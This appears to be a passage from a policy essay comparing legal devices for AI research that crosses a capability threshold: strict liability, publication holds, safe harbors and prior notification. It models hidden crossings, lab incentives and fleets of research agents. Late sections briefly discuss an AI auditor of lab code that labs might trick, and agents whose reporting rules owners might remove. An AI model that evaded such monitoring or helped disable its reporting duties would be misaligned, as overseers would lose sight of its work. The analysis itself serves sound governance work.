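Under strict liability alone, nobody reviews a plan before the run, so all 20 crossings can occur. A researcher who reports one pays the full fine. If 30% report anyway, the reviewing body learns of six methods and has to find the other 14 itself.

20 × (1 − 0.30) = 14 hidden

This assumes that the fine deters nobody. If laboratories dropped all their flagged plans to avoid it, only six crossings would occur, and about four would stay hidden. But a laboratory that expects to earn $20 million from a crossing would run the flagged plans anyway.

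Under a publication hold alone, all 20 crossings also occur. Discovering the method is legal, so researchers have less to fear from reporting it. If 90% report their methods, the reviewing body knows about 18 and two stay hidden. A hold therefore keeps officials better informed than strict liability does, but all 20 discoverers can go on using what they found.

The combined regime sends the 161 flagged plans to reviewers and lets the other 839 start at once. A safe harbor protects researchers who recorded an honest forecast. Those who report crossing the threshold must keep the method secret and stop using it. Six of the 839 experiments cross the threshold unexpectedly. If researchers report 90% of these crossings, an average of 0.6 stay hidden.

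6 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.6 hidden

Reviewers can't tell the 14 flagged crossings from the 147 harmless plans. If they refuse all 161, they prevent 14 discoveries and 147 lawful experiments. If they approve all 161 with conditions after a 30-day wait, they only delay the harmless experiments, but the 14 crossings still take place, in a secure facility with an inspector present. The second policy is easier to defend, but under it the combined regime allows as many discoveries as the other two regimes. The combined regime's advantage is that officials hear about 19 of the 20 discoveries almost immediately and can restrict their use.

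### When forecasting or reporting fails

The combined regime depends most on forecast quality and the share of surprise crossings that researchers report. The table gives the number of hidden crossings when one or both get worse.

| Assumptions (illustrative) | Strict liability alone | Publication hold alone | Combined regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 14 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Forecasts no better than chance | 14 | 2 | 1.7 |
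| Reporting falls to 30% | 14 | 14 | 4.2 |
| Both | 14 | 14 | 11.7 |

If forecasts are no better than chance, reviewing 161 plans catches about three crossings instead of 14.

161 × 0.02 ≈ 3

The combined regime loses most in this case. It delays 158 harmless experiments to supervise three crossings, while the other 17 surprise researchers. The other two regimes don't use the forecast, so their figures stay the same. But strict liability would also suffer if laboratories had been dropping flagged plans to avoid the fine. A laboratory that can't tell which plans are riskier faces an expected fine of $50,000 on each. If each experiment is worth $60,000, it will run all 1,000, and the number of crossings will rise from six to 20.

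If reporting under the safe harbor falls to 30%, about four of the six surprise crossings stay hidden. If researchers distrust the safe harbor in particular, only the combined regime does worse. If they no longer trust the reviewing body at all, the publication hold worsens most, with its hidden crossings rising from two to 14. Results under strict liability change little because its reporting rate was already 30%.

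The two failures could easily happen together. If the safe harbor has a 1% limit and nobody can forecast better than the 2% average, no plan qualifies, and researchers may report as rarely as they would under strict liability. Almost as many crossings would then go unreported under the combined regime as under strict liability, and researchers would still face the waiting period.

### What each device does

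| Device | When it acts | Needs a forecast? | Surprise crossing | Cost to harmless research | How people evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior notification | Before the run | Yes, unless a fact such as an unlisted technique triggers it | Usually goes ahead | Waiting, and sometimes refusal | Not filing, or calling the main run a pilot |
| Pre-registration | Before the run, as a record only | Yes | Goes ahead, with the forecast on file | A little paperwork | Writing a low probability, or running first and registering later |
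| Stop-and-report rule | During the run | No | Stops early if the gain appears in stages | Halts methods whose gains would have faded | Skipping the small runs, or using unlogged chips |
| Strict liability | After the result | No, but a forecast helps avoid fines | Brings the full penalty | Researchers abandon lawful projects | Hiding the result, or never running the baseline |
| Safe harbor | After the result | Yes, recorded before the run | Brings no penalty if the researcher meets the conditions | Keeping evidence for the forecast | Running a secret pilot, then recording a low estimate |
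| Publication hold | Between result and disclosure | No | Stays with the people who know it | Short delays after mistaken measurements | Leaking the method, or exploiting it privately |

Only prior notification and a stop-and-report rule can directly stop an experiment before anyone has measured the full gain. Neither can stop a crossing that is both unpredicted and sudden.

A rule could also stop a single run partway through. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language models the first 20% of each of 682 real training runs, along with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best model scored 0.66 on loss curves, and the best curve-fitting method, which used only the numbers, scored 0.62. On the noisier reward curves from reinforcement learning (training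 by trial and error), the best model scored 0.43 and the best curve-fitting method 0.13.

One of their tests resembles a surprise crossing more closely. It used 36 pairs of runs that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20% of each run. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. Two language models that were given a description of the change picked the better run in all 36 pairs. A checkpoint after 3.6 hours of the 18-hour run might therefore catch some crossings that the early results don't show, provided the software reads the code too. But the pairs came from one small set of runs, and knowing which run will win doesn't establish whether its gain will pass 1.5x. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail, so sudden changes late in a run may be hard to predict in general.

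### How the devices affect one another

A publication hold works only on results that researchers report, and harsh penalties discourage reporting. If a legislature added strict liability to the hold and reporting fell from 90% to 30%, officials could apply the hold to six methods instead of 18. In this example, strict liability would have to prevent most of the crossings to make up for the lost reports.

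The draft agreement does not resolve this conflict. Article IX calls for both deterrent penalties and reports of accidental discoveries, but it has no explicit safe harbor for the discoverer. Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that penalties may need to be severe.

Article X might protect the discoverer by accident. It forbids retaliation, including civil or criminal action, against people who provide credible information about violations in good faith. It covers researchers but doesn't specify whether they can report their own violations. If they can, the article would in effect be a safe harbor that doesn't require a forecast, but someone could also cross the threshold on purpose and then report it. Either way, the article protects their colleagues. It also voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop an employee from reporting. Each member of a five-person team would then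 know that any of the other four could safely report a hidden crossing, which gives the team a reason to report it first.

Pre-registration does little by itself, but a safe harbor can't work without it. With a forecast recorded for every plan before the run, a safe harbor can exclude the 14 flagged crossings and cover the six surprises.

Prior notification without any protection encourages laboratories to keep quiet. Suppose a laboratory faces a $5 million fine for a crossing and a 50% chance of detection. If it notifies the reviewing body of a flagged plan, officials will check the result, so detection becomes nearly certain and the expected fine for a crossing nearly doubles.

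Without notice: 14 ÷ 161 × 0.5 × $5 million ≈ $217,000

With notice: 14 ÷ 161 × $5 million ≈ $435,000

Filing therefore costs the laboratory about $217,000 on top of the delay. A penalty for not filing could offset that cost, but officials would have to discover the unfiled experiment. It would be simpler to waive the fine for a crossing in any experiment that reviewers approved, as long as the laboratory followed their conditions. That would extend the safe harbor to flagged plans, which makes sense because an inspector would be watching them.

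Stopping the use of a reported method is harder than stopping a paper. Bansal and colleagues had two language models each implement the same 66 ideas for improving a machine-learning model. For 58 of the ideas, the two scores were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs were identical. A short description is often enough to reproduce a result, so restricting access to the original code achieves little if someone can still describe the idea.

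### A university group

A university group might run ten unflagged experiments a year. At the rate in the example, it would have about a 7% chance of a surprise crossing each year.

1 − (1 − 6 ÷ 839)^10 ≈ 0.07

Under strict liability, one unlucky result could cost a university group more than its research budget. The safe harbor therefore helps such a group more than anyone else, but only if it can produce a credible forecast. Wang and colleagues needed 8,572 H100 hours to collect 480 records for one small language model. A group with 16 H100s would have to run them continuously for about 22 days to do the same.

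Public records could reduce this disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on publicly logged runs, and it matched the best large language model at forecasting loss curves, though it did worse on rewards. A reviewing body could give universities a similar forecaster for free, but it would first have to adapt the forecaster to predict gains before a run starts.

University researchers would bear most of the burden of a hold, but they can easily report a method and stop using it, since they have no product to put it in. The regime would mostly work for them if the safe harbor were dependable and the reviewing body released harmless papers quickly.

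A few academics might continue their research despite a ban. Scher lists "rogue academics and less-resourced researchers" among the three main threats to such a ban, and expects these researchers to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all.

### A frontier laboratory

A large laboratory has the records, staff and lawyers to meet every duty in the combined regime. If it plans 200 experiments a year like those in the example, reviewers would examine about 32, and the other 168 would produce one or two surprise crossings. The laboratory could tolerate the delays, and a publication hold would affect it little.

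Even with a safe harbor, a developer can profit from hiding a crossing. Suppose it values a hidden method at $20 million, and would lose that value and pay $5 million if the authorities found it. If the safe harbor lets the developer report without a fine or other significant cost, hiding the crossing is still profitable on average until the chance of detection (*q*) reaches 80%.

(1 − q) × $20 million = q × $5 million, so q = 0.8

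Under strict liability with the same $5 million fine for reported and concealed crossings, hiding the method would cost less on average than reporting it, unless detection were certain. Reporting would cost $5 million every time, while concealment would cost $5 million only if it were detected.

A detection rate above 80% is hard to reach with occasional inspections but more realistic with people inside the company. In late November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would place independent evaluators with "employee-like access" in AI companies, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He wants them to test model safety, but they could also monitor experimental results as they arrive. Scher also suggests having an AI system read all of a laboratory's code and experiment logs and report only possible violations, so that inspectors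 don't need to see the company's other secrets. He warns that the laboratory might trick the AI, and that outsiders would need proof that the AI had checked everything.

### A fleet of AI agents

Agents change the number of experiments most of all. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let a coding agent work on a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that together made a larger model train 11% faster. VentureBeat reports that the training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 hours.

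2.02 ÷ 1.80 ≈ 1.12

The average improvement was therefore about 0.6%, and no single change came near 1.5x. At the example's rate of 2%, 14 of the 700 experiments would have been crossings. One agent adjusting one small model is weak evidence about research in general, but it suggests that 2% is much too high for routine tuning.

The total gain could still become large. If the agent made the same progress every two days and the improvements multiplied fully, the total would pass 1.5x in eight days.

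1.12^4 ≈ 1.57

Progress would probably slow as the agent used up the easy changes. Even so, a threshold for each experiment would never apply, so neither would any of the devices in the table. The rule could instead measure every result against a baseline fixed on a set date. The agent's owner could then see the total approaching 1.5x and stop before reaching it, although the experiment that crossed the threshold might have added only half a percent.

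A limit on finished models would also catch accumulated gains. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to pass common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be. According to Inc. Russia, he acknowledges that scores are hard to compare because companies train on different data, and that some methods, such as training models to reason step by step, greatly increase capability without changing perplexity.

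A fleet would spend nearly all its time waiting for 30-day reviews, and human reviewers would struggle to keep up. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Amodei's outline suggests that developers might instead wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. That would mean one wait per model instead of one per experiment, but it wouldn't restrict agents running on older models.

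Agents can keep records much more easily than people can, because writing a forecast before every run takes them almost no effort. Bansal and colleagues also found no sign that models are more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. But checking the forecasts against results would be harder than it seems. *rTaste* notes that some research systems record the outcomes they expect, run small pilots, and then carry out only the best-supported ideas in full. The other forecasts are never tested at full scale, so a fleet's record could look accurate because the agent had dropped the ideas it misjudged.

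Developers could also build the legal duties into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes agents that follow their users' instructions unless doing so would breach a treaty. Such an agent couldn't apply a 1.5x threshold before an experiment, because it wouldn't know the gain. If it refused every experiment that might cross the threshold, it would do no research. But it could follow procedural rules, such as filing a forecast, stopping at 1.3x and reporting the result. An agent that always reported would bring the reporting rate close to 100% whatever the penalty, as long as its owner couldn't switch that behaviour off.

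Scher expects close monitoring of AI systems to raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. He also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the best model matched the scores of the best human experts with less than half the experimental computing time, at about a thirtieth of the cost. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could therefore support more research as agents improve, without any added chips. If its owner removed the reporting rules from the agents, there might be no human colleague who knew enough to report a crossing.
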